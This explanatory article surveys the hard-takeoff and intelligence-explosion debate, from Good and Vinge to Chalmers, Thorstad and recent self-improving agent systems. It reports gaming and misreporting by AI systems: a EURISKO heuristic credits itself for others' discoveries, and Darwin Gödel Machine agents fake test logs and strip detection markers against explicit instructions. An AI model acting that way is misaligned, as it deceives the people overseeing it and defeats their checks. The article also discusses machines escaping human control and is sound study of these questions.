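# Hard takeoff and the claim that self-programming machines could surpass humans in intelligence and morality

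## What is a hard takeoff, and where did the idea come from?

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical event in which machine intelligence rises from about the human level to far beyond it within minutes to months, too fast for society to respond. In a soft takeoff, the same increase takes years or decades, with intermediate stages that people can see and react to. The usual mechanism for a hard takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which a machine improves itself, including its ability to make further improvements. Writers on the subject call the resulting machine a superintelligence, meaning that it far exceeds the best humans at practically all intellectual work.

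Most of the literature is about whether machines could surpass people in intelligence. A smaller part is about whether they could also surpass people in morality, as the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall claimed in 2007 in response to the fear that a hard takeoff would produce a monster. Neither claim implies the other, since a machine could become brilliant and stay indifferent to right and wrong, or be no smarter than an average person and still be more honest than most.

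### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The argument goes back to Irving John Good, a British statistician and colleague of Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, the machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

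Good did not say how fast the intelligence explosion would be. His reasoning shows at most that each machine could design a better one. He left open how much better each machine would be and how long each round would take (the generation time), and most of the later dispute about takeoff concerns those two quantities.

Good did give a reason to think that machines would not stay at the human level for long. B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of only average human intelligence would be a bad investment, but he thought it fairly probable that whoever could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money. Good (1962) had already argued similarly that going from the mind of a small lizard to that of a human baby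 would multiply the expense many times, while going from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton would add a small percentage. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. If Good was right about the costs, the range of human ability is narrow, and an improving machine would cross it quickly.

Good was both hopeful and wary. The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good later estimated that the machine would be worth perhaps a million times as much as the economist John Maynard Keynes, but he was unsure whether that value would be positive or negative. In an earlier IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he named both utopia and human extermination as possible results, and concluded that the important thing was to give the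 machines the aim of serving human beings.

### The Singularity and the seed AI

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the event its popular name, the Singularity. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list on Vinge's web page, dates his first printed piece on the subject to January 1983, in the magazine *Omni*. Later writers cite his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which credited the word to John von Neumann, who had used it for the ordinary acceleration of technology. Vinge meant something narrower, the creation of minds greater than human ones, and he expected it within thirty years. A self-improving computer was one of four routes he described. The others were that large networks might "wake up", people might merge closely with their computers, or biologists might find ways to raise human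 intelligence directly.

Vinge made explicit the acceleration that Good had left unstated. He argued that once greater-than-human minds drive progress, it will include the creation of still greater minds "on a still-shorter time scale". He compared this to evolution. Natural selection tests solutions by letting animals live or die, while people can test them in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such tests faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between people and lower animals. He thought the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers involved, and he wondered what the world would look like a month or two, or a day or two, afterwards.

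Vinge also thought that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence. He wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He called a human-like mind that merely runs very fast "weakly superhuman", while a "strongly superhuman" mind would also differ in quality. To illustrate the difference, he suggested that a dog's mind, run fast enough to live a thousand years of dog life, might never arrive at a single human insight.

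Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the idea from a prediction into a design problem. He was then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Seed AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum devoted to such questions, credits him with the term "seed AI" for a general artificial intelligence that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. It may start with very little intelligence, as long as it has the right capacity to grow. Yudkowsky contrasted this with the way people improve. A scientist's discoveries make further discoveries easier, but the human brain is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago, whereas a seed AI would improve its own equivalent of the brain.

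Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, listed further reasons why machines might pass the human level very quickly by human standards: they could add hardware, and transistors switch far faster than neurons fire. From this he drew the rule that any safety measure will fail in the long run if it works only while the machine has limited intelligence or believes something false. By 2007 people who shared the worry were calling a sudden rise past the human level a "hard takeoff". Yudkowsky also came to use the word "foom", and in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) he debated the idea at book length with the economist Robin Hanson, who was sceptical.

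### Hall and the superhuman psychopath

Hall's 2007 book *Beyond AI: Creating the Conscience of the Machine* argues that machines could be moral agents and that their builders ought to make them so. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007), an article based on one of the book's chapters, recalls that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the founding meeting of artificial intelligence research, already listed self-improvement as a topic. After decades of failed attempts, many researchers came to call the hope of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall disagreed, arguing that the scientific community keeps extending what it can learn with no visible limit, and that anyone who can build a machine with human-level intelligence can build one that imitates the scientific community.

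In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a later chapter of the book, Hall described the hard takeoff as the sudden appearance of a psychopathic AI at a superhuman level, so powerful in the extreme versions that it dominates the world almost overnight. He doubted it would happen that fast, and thought it more likely that a full decade would separate the first general, self-improving AIs from machines significantly more capable than people. He also noted that a government or company could surprise the world by developing a machine slowly and in secret, which means that a soft takeoff could look hard to people outside the laboratory.

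Hall used "superhuman psychopath" to mean an AI without a conscience, which he defined as the moral equipment built into a mind together with the ethic it inherits from its culture. He thought the people who wrote the first AIs would decide whether to give them a conscience, while others worried that a self-improving machine might delete its own or write successors without one. Hall considered it almost certain that somebody would build a psychopath anyway. He was still hopeful, because he claimed that humans have become better mostly by becoming smarter and that machines could carry the same process further.

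Hall quoted Good's passage on the intelligence explosion but stopped one sentence before Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to help people control it. In effect, Hall's chapter replaces that condition with the goal of a machine that people would not need to control.

### Knowing, caring and doing

"Morally better" can refer to several capacities, and a machine could have one without the others. Moral knowledge is knowing what is right, moral motivation is being moved to do it, and moral conduct is doing it. A swindler may know that fraud is wrong and feel no pull to stop. A loving parent may want to do right and still give a child the wrong medicine. Hall's chapter gives an example of conduct changing by itself. Psychologists at Newcastle University ran a coffee stand on the honour system and changed the picture above the price list each week. They collected nearly three times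 as much money in weeks with a picture of eyes as in weeks with flowers. If the result is sound, the drinkers behaved better because they felt watched, since it is hard to believe that the picture taught them anything new about stealing.

Good, Yudkowsky and Hall had different capacities in mind. Good's advice to give machines the aim of serving people concerns motivation. Yudkowsky explained "Friendly" as a set of external behaviours, or conduct, and left the inner workings open. Hall's two-part conscience roughly covers knowledge and motivation, and he expected good conduct to follow from them.

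How much intelligence contributes to moral behavior depends partly on how intelligence is defined. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) defines it as the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are, across a wide variety of environments. By that definition, a more intelligent machine need not be more honest or more modest. A superhuman psychopath would then be a machine that could pass any ethics exam without being moved by the answers, and whose behavior could be indistinguishable from a saint's for as long as behaving well served its goals.

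### How fast is hard?

Two scales for the speed of a takeoff are in common use, and they measure different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes both. One comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. On this scale, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. The term "hard takeoff" usually covers his fast range and the quick end of his moderate one.

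In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined takeoff speed by economic growth instead. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be very fast, since doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year. World output has lately grown at about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in a little over twenty years. Under Christiano's definition, the world gets a warning only in a slow takeoff, when several years of extraordinary growth come before the explosive year.

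A takeoff can be fast on one scale and slow on the other. Suppose a laboratory takes a system from human level to superintelligence in a week but keeps it off the market. That is a fast takeoff by Bostrom's measure, but it would not yet appear in economic statistics. As Sarma and colleagues point out, the reverse is also possible: machines could improve in modest steps while businesses adopt each one so quickly that the economy is transformed. Neither scale depends on when human-level AI arrives, so someone who expects it next year may still expect gradual progress afterwards.

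### What "programming itself" means for present systems

Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky wrote before anyone had built the language models that now dominate the field. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. It can answer questions and write software by doing this repeatedly. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions, that determine how it turns input into output. Training automatically adjusts the weights, first on large bodies of text and then, commonly, by rewarding some outputs over others. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor and reading the results. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that passes it instructions, stores its notes and carries out its commands. Compute is the processing power needed to train models, run them and test ideas about them.

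Such a system resembles Good's guess more than the original idea of a seed AI. Good expected vast artificial neural circuitry that would learn by positive and negative reinforcement and would have to handle ordinary language easily. Nobody writes a model's weights line by line, so the model has no readable source code for its intelligence that it could edit.

An AI system can still take part in changing itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sorts the ways it can do this by the layer that changes. A system can revise its instructions, build up a memory or a library of reusable skills, alter its weights (for instance by training on examples it wrote), or rewrite the code of its scaffold. Less directly, it can help build its successor by writing the training software and running the experiments for the new model.

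Not all of these changes are recursive self-improvement. Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed older kinds of self-improving software in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, and Zhang and colleagues adopt his three levels. At the lowest level, a program changes its own code without getting better at anything, as some computer viruses do. Weak self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method, and the gains shrink as the method approaches its limits. Strong self-improvement also makes the system better at improving itself, and only this could drive the kind of intelligence explosion Good described. In July 2026 Zhang and colleagues placed virtually all current models at the weak level and judged that no deployed system had convincingly reached the strong one. Their standard applies to a system that improves itself on its own. A laboratory where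 people and models build the next model together is a wider feedback loop, and its progress could accelerate before any single machine in it meets that standard.

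## Why would a machine that can improve itself overtake humans quickly?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is only a few sentences long, and it skips several steps. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled them in and numbered his premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can say which premise is false. He wrote "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is his name for superintelligence, which he pictured as being as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises and a conclusion, all of which assume that no "defeater" gets in the way:

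1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. AI++ will therefore exist before too long.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban. Chalmers thought a lack of will or active prevention was most likely to block the process. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not try it, for fear that a foreign power would create such systems first.

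Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. On these timescales, the argument does not imply a hard takeoff, because it would still hold if AI++ arrived forty years after AI. He thought "within years" was a reasonable guess for the later steps, but that guess needs further reasons to support it.

Chalmers supported the first premise with two arguments. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The brain also appears to be a machine, and engineers could in principle simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior. Some philosophers, including John Searle, hold that such a simulation might have no mind. Chalmers set that objection aside by measuring intelligence by behavior alone, because a machine that acted superintelligently would transform the world whether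 or not it was conscious.

The move from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers called a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since Chalmers noted that better sex does not lead to genius babies. Simulating a brain more accurately also stops adding intelligence at some point. Machine learning, which produced today's language models, looks extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. It would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the maximum possible intelligence, though a critic could still claim that humans are already close to it.

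### The proportionality thesis

The move from AI+ to AI++ is Good's chain of machines designing better machines. The chain gets far only if the gains do not fade. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, under which an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

How far machines could surpass humans depends on whether the gains shrink from one machine to the next. If every machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first. Chalmers also considered the possibility that a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. In that case the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many machines follow.

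Chalmers thought that gains were more likely to grow than to shrink. He argued that Alan Turing's advantage in design ability over an average person was fairly small, yet it allowed him to design a computer when an average person would design nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many people may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer, and Turing's machines could not design anything themselves. Thorstad is right that the example cannot support a claim about dozens of generations. Chalmers himself called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of its kind, and he offered a weaker version of the thesis, which has to hold for only one type of system, and only until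 that type reaches superintelligence.

It is also unclear what "10 per cent more intelligent" means. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers had accepted this and limited his argument to scales that roughly match ordinary judgments of intelligence. He also offered a version that needs no general measure, only some ability that makes its owner better at creating systems with more of the same ability. Programming is an obvious candidate. Other abilities, such as doing science or waging war, would grow explosively only to the extent that they improve along with programming, and Chalmers left open how far they would.

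Walsh also objects that the argument confuses being good at a task with being good at getting better at it. Yampolskiy (2017) replies in *The Singularity May Be Near* that Chalmers explicitly assumes that the two are linked. Chalmers therefore did not confuse them, but his assumption still needs evidence.

### Where the speed would come from

A chain of ever better machines could take centuries. The simplest reason to expect it to go faster is that computers get faster. Chalmers traces this argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Once human-level machines do the designing, the first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits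 would stop the process at some finite speed, but Chalmers saw no reason to think that human brains are near those limits. The argument only requires machines to become faster, not more intelligent, although he thought the two kinds of growth would work well together.

Hall doubted that a hard takeoff would happen, but he gave some of the most vivid figures for how fast an AI could work. He calculated that ten years after a human-level AI arrived, hardware of the same cost would run its software at 1,000 times human speed. Hall wrote that the AI could then read a book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes and produce a human lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. A thousandfold gain in ten years requires speed to double every year, though. If it doubled every two years, as Moore's law for computer chips is usually stated, the gain would be only 32-fold.

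Machines also have advantages that do not depend on faster chips. The owner of a trained AI can copy the program instead of teaching each new one from the beginning, as a university must do with students. Hall expected AIs to pass on learned concepts more efficiently than people do with language, much as bacteria exchange pieces of DNA, and to start with the memories of many earlier machines. Every machine could then use what any one of them had discovered.

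Bostrom's *Superintelligence* combines all these factors into one ratio. In Thorstad's account of it, the rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the design effort going into the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit.

For example, suppose that a system scores 10 on some scale and that one more point costs 10 units of effort. Its human developers supply 10 units a month, and the system supplies as many units as its score. Total effort is then 20 units a month, and the score rises by 2 points a month. When the score reaches 100, total effort is 110 units a month, and the speed depends on what has happened to the cost:

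| Cost of one more point at a score of 100 | Gain per month |
| --- | --- |
| 1 unit (improvement has become easier) | 110 points |
| 10 units (no change) | 11 points |
| 100 units (improvement has become harder) | 1.1 points |

If the effort needed for further improvement has risen to 100 units, the system improves more slowly than it did at the start, even though it is ten times as capable.

Bostrom's example assumes that improvement becomes easier. In it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. He defends the assumption with Moore's law: if a constant amount of effort keeps doubling a system's capacity every 18 months, each further unit of capacity must take less effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the amount of research it took to double the capacity of chips rose eighteenfold.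 This seriously weakens the case for Bostrom's curve, which depends on improvement taking less and less effort. The objection doesn't affect the ratio itself, which people on both sides can use to say where they disagree.

### Hall's objections, and how they have aged

Hall thought that unlimited self-improvement was possible in principle, so his objections are about how fast it would happen. The first was hardware. In 2007 he estimated that only the top ten or so supercomputers in the world could run a human-level AI, that they cost millions of dollars each, and that nobody had bought them for AI experiments. Even a whole supercomputer would give only one ordinary mind. The economic objection no longer holds, since companies now build very large data centres mainly for AI. But a machine that needs better chips must still wait for somebody to build the factory.

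Hall next objected that the software did not exist. Even with a complete theory of the mind, he argued, engineers would need years to turn it into a program, and the early versions would be slow and full of bugs. But engineers built language models without such a theory, by letting training find the structure. Hall was right that the early versions would be unreliable. He also noted that old software is usually much less efficient than later software for the same job, and that better algorithms have tended to speed programs up about as much as better hardware has. He meant this as a reason to expect slow early AIs, but it also means an AI could later become much faster on the same hardware.

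Hall predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was then one of the least developed branches of AI. This has turned out to be wrong about programmers. Language models came into wide use for writing software before driverless trucks became common. Code is text, so models have a great deal of it to learn from, and a computer can quickly check whether a program runs. Hall was talking about human-level AIs, and today's models still fall short of people in some ways, but his reason for the prediction was that machines were bad at programming, and they no longer are. This matters for takeoff because programming is part of building the next AI.

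Hall also argued that expertise takes time, since people need years to grow up and about another decade to become expert in a field. The obvious reply is that a machine has to learn a field only once, because its owner can then copy it, and Hall's own remarks about inherited memories support that reply. He also argued that scientists need time to develop a theory and engineers need more time to apply it. This point is harder to answer, because some experiments can't be sped up by thinking faster.

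Hall's strongest objection was that the first artificial computer scientist would simply add one more scientist to the large field already working on AI. He expected progress to accelerate noticeably only when the AIs' total effort began to rival that of all the human researchers. Before then, he thought, a breakthrough would speed things up mostly by attracting money and talent. The objection relied on his estimate of the hardware. A world with ten computers that can each run one mind can have only about ten artificial scientists. The objection is much weaker if a company can run thousands of copies of its best artificial researcher, provided that the copies are worth about as much as the same number of people.

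That condition is disputed. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to Thorstad and other critics by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author, defends the idea of rapid progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. In an online discussion of the paper, the co-author asked readers to imagine duplicating Ava, a talented researcher at a top laboratory. Her copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain. A laboratory that hired more people instead would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. A critic answered that a company full of Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory", with all of her blind spots and nobody to argue with her. The critic expected a few copies to increase output roughly in proportion to their number, and further copies to add less and less. In 2007, Hall had similarly worried that a single mind, however fast, might become stuck in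 its ways. He thought unlimited self-improvement would need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists.

Hall acknowledged one way he could be wrong. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, believed that ordinary computers were already powerful enough for human-level intelligence and that the brain was needlessly complicated, as a bird is compared with an airplane. If somebody found a simple, general learning algorithm, there would be plenty of hardware to run it. Hall suspected that Minsky was closer to the truth than most researchers thought, but he expected any AI capable of runaway improvement to need a great deal of computation to search through possibilities.

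He also thought that many stories of an overnight takeoff were circular. The Daily Omnivore's *Recursive Self-improvement* (2015) quotes him as saying that they "seem to assume hyperhuman capabilities at the starting point of the self-improvement process". Chalmers's version avoids this problem because each machine has to be only somewhat better at design than its maker. But the takeoff would then last longer than one night, unless each generation took only minutes or hours.

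### Hanson and Yudkowsky on where the growth would happen

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a long exchange of blog posts about whether one small team's machine could outgrow everybody else. Hanson, an economist, doubted it, but he thought machine intelligence might make the world economy grow many times faster than it does now.

Hanson argued that progress usually comes from many small improvements by different people. An inventor buys tools and ideas from others and sells the results, and rivals soon copy what works. Farming and industry each sped up growth enormously, but neither let a single village or workshop take over the world. He thought intelligence was similar, because a mind is capable mostly through knowing many useful things, and a new AI would have to get most of them from the rest of the economy.

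Yudkowsky replied that farming and industry were a poor guide because neither had changed the human brain, while a seed AI would improve its own equivalent of a brain. He also doubted that rivals could keep up by trading, since a part from one AI might not work in an AI with a different design. His favorite evidence was that a fairly small change in brains separates humans from chimpanzees, and that chimpanzees did not share in what humans gained from it.

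Hall noted that Neanderthals had brains about 10 per cent larger than those of modern humans, but their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years, and they disappeared from Europe within about 6,000 years of our arrival. He took this as a sign that humans had crossed a threshold into general, perhaps unlimited, learning. If he was right, a small difference in design can have huge effects at a threshold. This doesn't show that there is another threshold above ours. Hall thought there might not be, in which case machines would be faster and have more capacity than people but could not understand anything that people could not eventually learn.

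Language models partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. They learned from an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge would suggest, and several companies have built models of similar ability instead of one team leaving the rest behind. But the models learned through a general method, with little of the hand-coding that researchers once thought necessary, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. This evidence doesn't settle what would happen if one company's models took over most of the work of improving its models, since the company could keep that advantage to itself for a while.

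### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may reach something like human intelligence, but he disputes the claim that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He says this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth so often levels off. He cites a 1960 model of world population that fitted the past well but predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

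Thorstad expects progress in artificial intelligence to slow down partly because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the remaining ideas would still be hard to find.

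The usual reply is that harder problems slow progress only if research effort grows too slowly to offset them. By Thorstad's figures, each doubling in computer chips came to need eighteen times as much research, but the doublings continued for decades because the industry kept adding people and money. Human researchers are expensive and take decades to raise. If better AI meant many more artificial researchers, effort might grow faster than difficulty. Whether it would is a question for growth models.

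Thorstad also argues that one slow step can hold up a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a program without limit but cannot speed up the last tenth, the program becomes at most ten times as fast. The same limit would apply to AI research if a tenth of its time went into building power plants or waiting for experiments. This is a good argument against unlimited acceleration, but a tenfold acceleration would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

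He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, he reports, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Walsh's point about scales applies here too. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds. Whether progress in chess counts as slow depends on which of these measures matters.

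*Rebooting the singularity* answers Thorstad partly by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and almost as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reaches a similar view. It calls the most extreme takeoffs "highly improbable" but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety. Thorstad's arguments mostly concern how long acceleration could last. A burst of progress that ended after a year or two would not be the singularity he rejects, but it could still be a hard takeoff if it took machines far enough past humans.

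## What can programs that rewrite themselves do so far?

How long a change takes to test depends on whether an AI system rewrites its scaffold, its weights, its training procedure or a whole successor. The system can test a new scaffold as soon as it saves the file. A new training procedure needs a training run, and in *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) contrast five-minute experiments on tiny models with the multi-week runs they needed for a model with 30 billion weights. This is one reason most self-rewriting programs have changed the software around a model rather than the model itself. In July 2026, the *Der Spiegel* article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) reported that no AI could yet create a complete, improved copy of itself.

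### EURISKO and the Gödel machine

The best-known early attempt is EURISKO, which the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around 1980. His earlier program AM started with elementary ideas about sets and used a couple of hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, to look for interesting new concepts. It got as far as prime numbers, then stopped finding interesting ones. Lenat thought this happened because AM's concepts changed while its heuristics stayed the same. So in EURISKO he stored each heuristic in the same format as any other concept, as a record of when to apply the rule, what to do and how useful it had been. This allowed heuristics to work on each other. For example, if a rule helped only occasionally, another rule could write a more specialised version of it.

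In 1981 and 1982 EURISKO designed the fleets that won a national tournament of Traveller, a game of space battles. Lenat looked through its results each morning and threw out the bad ones, and he gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the win. One of the program's new heuristics earned a very high rating by finding valuable discoveries and entering its own name as their discoverer, an early case of a system exploiting the measure used to rate it.

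Lenat later explained why EURISKO stalled. AM's concepts were short pieces of Lisp, a programming language close to mathematical notation, so a small change to the code often produced another meaningful mathematical idea. Heuristics were longer and more complicated, and a small change usually turned them into nonsense. He also concluded that EURISKO lacked ordinary knowledge of the world, and in 1984 he began a project called Cyc to write that knowledge down by hand. Language models supply part of what was missing, because they have learned from a great deal of code and the edits they propose are much more likely to make sense than random ones.

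The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber dealt with bad edits differently. His Gödel machine (2003) is a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. It runs ordinary problem-solving software next to a program that searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms describing the machine's hardware, its present code, its environment and the utility it has to maximise. It looks for a theorem of this form:

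expected utility if the machine switches to the new code now > expected utility if it keeps the old code and goes on searching

Once the search finds such a proof, the machine switches. The right-hand side includes the chance of finding an even better rewrite later, so the machine does not simply accept the first small gain. The machine can also rewrite its proof searcher, so the same rule covers improvements to how it improves itself.

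Such proofs are rarely available. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a test-running tool to a coding agent, which sounds useful but may confuse an agent that works with a different setup. Whether the tool helps depends on the model's training and on the task, and nobody has axioms for either. Jiang Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed self-improving systems, also prove that no general procedure can decide in every case whether a change is an improvement. Some changes may still be provable improvements, but a machine that required proof would probably change very little.

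### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jenny Zhang, Hu and their colleagues kept Schmidhuber's self-rewriting program and replaced the proof with a test. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The agent goes into an archive, and a cycle begins:

1. The software picks a parent from the archive. A high score improves an agent's chances, and so does having few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
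2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the test, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The copy attempts ten programming tasks, then fifty more if it can still edit code. The most promising copies go on to a total of 200.
4. Any copy that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The tasks came from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of them, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. It had added a tool for replacing a few characters without rewriting the whole file, and a routine that made several attempts and had a model choose the best. The archive was important because progress was uneven. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, but their descendants went on to beat every earlier agent. When the researchers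 kept only the latest version, one bad change made later progress harder.

The gains carried over to another benchmark and another model. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9 per cent of the tasks in a different benchmark, Polyglot, compared with 14.2 per cent for the first agent. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved scaffold solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19 per cent for the original scaffold.

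People supplied the goal, the benchmark and the computers. They also wrote the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the agents could not edit those rules. The model's weights never changed, so all of the improvement came from using the same model better. A single run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer one.

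The system also gamed the measure used to score it. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company where several of the researchers worked, reported that an agent had faked a log that made it look as if it had tested its code. The researchers then asked the system to fix this fault, which they detected using special markers in the text. Some of the resulting agents removed the markers, against explicit instructions, and so scored well without fixing the fault.

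Later systems changed parts of the design that the Darwin Gödel Machine had kept fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how well their whole line of descendants performs, because the best current agent does not always produce the best descendants. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the improvement procedure editable. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a hand-written step turned test results into an instruction for the next change. A hyperagent combines the part that solves tasks and the part that makes changes in one program, and can rewrite both. In experiments, hyperagents added a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. They also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, where the original Darwin Gödel Machine had struggled. The researchers still supplied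 the tests and a frozen model, and they say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Programs that improve training

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, searches for better algorithms. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. Some of the programs it works on help train Gemini. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made a matrix-multiplication routine 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

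The models had thus made their own successors slightly faster to train. This is a feedback loop, but a weak one, since if every generation cut training time by 1 per cent, it would take 69 generations to halve it. Google DeepMind called the gains moderate and said that the feedback took months. Engineers chose the routine, wrote the evaluator and supplied the data centres. A faster routine also doesn't make Gemini better at finding further improvements unless the company uses the savings to train a better model.

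A-Evolve-Training, an Amazon system, automates post-training, the stage in which developers take a model that has learned from general text and train it further on particular kinds of task. Shi and colleagues ran it for four rounds on a 30-billion-weight model, aiming to do well in a public competition on logic puzzles. In each round, eight copies of a coding agent began with the same human-written training software. One copy ran the software unchanged to measure how much scores varied by chance. The other seven each tried a different kind of change, such as a new mix of training examples. A supervising agent then used the results to rewrite the plan for the next round.

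| Round | Best internal score | Competition score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system came eighth out of roughly 4,000 entries. In the third round, the agents raised the internal score sharply by training the model to do better on equation puzzles, but the competition score barely moved. Under the next plan, the agents would accept a lower internal score if a change helped in the competition. Shi and colleagues call this a discovery, because the system changed what it counted as evidence. However, the supervising agent was following fixed instructions from people to treat the competition score as authoritative and to watch for a gap between the two scores.

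The competition score rose by two points in each of the first two rounds and by one point in each of the last two. Progress may be starting to level off, but four rounds are too few to tell, and the team ran the whole process only once. It is also unclear whether the system got better at improving models, because every round started from the original training software and only the plan carried over. The newly trained model did not take over the research. The team has since run the system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights, but there is no human result at those sizes to compare with.

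### Does the improver itself get better?

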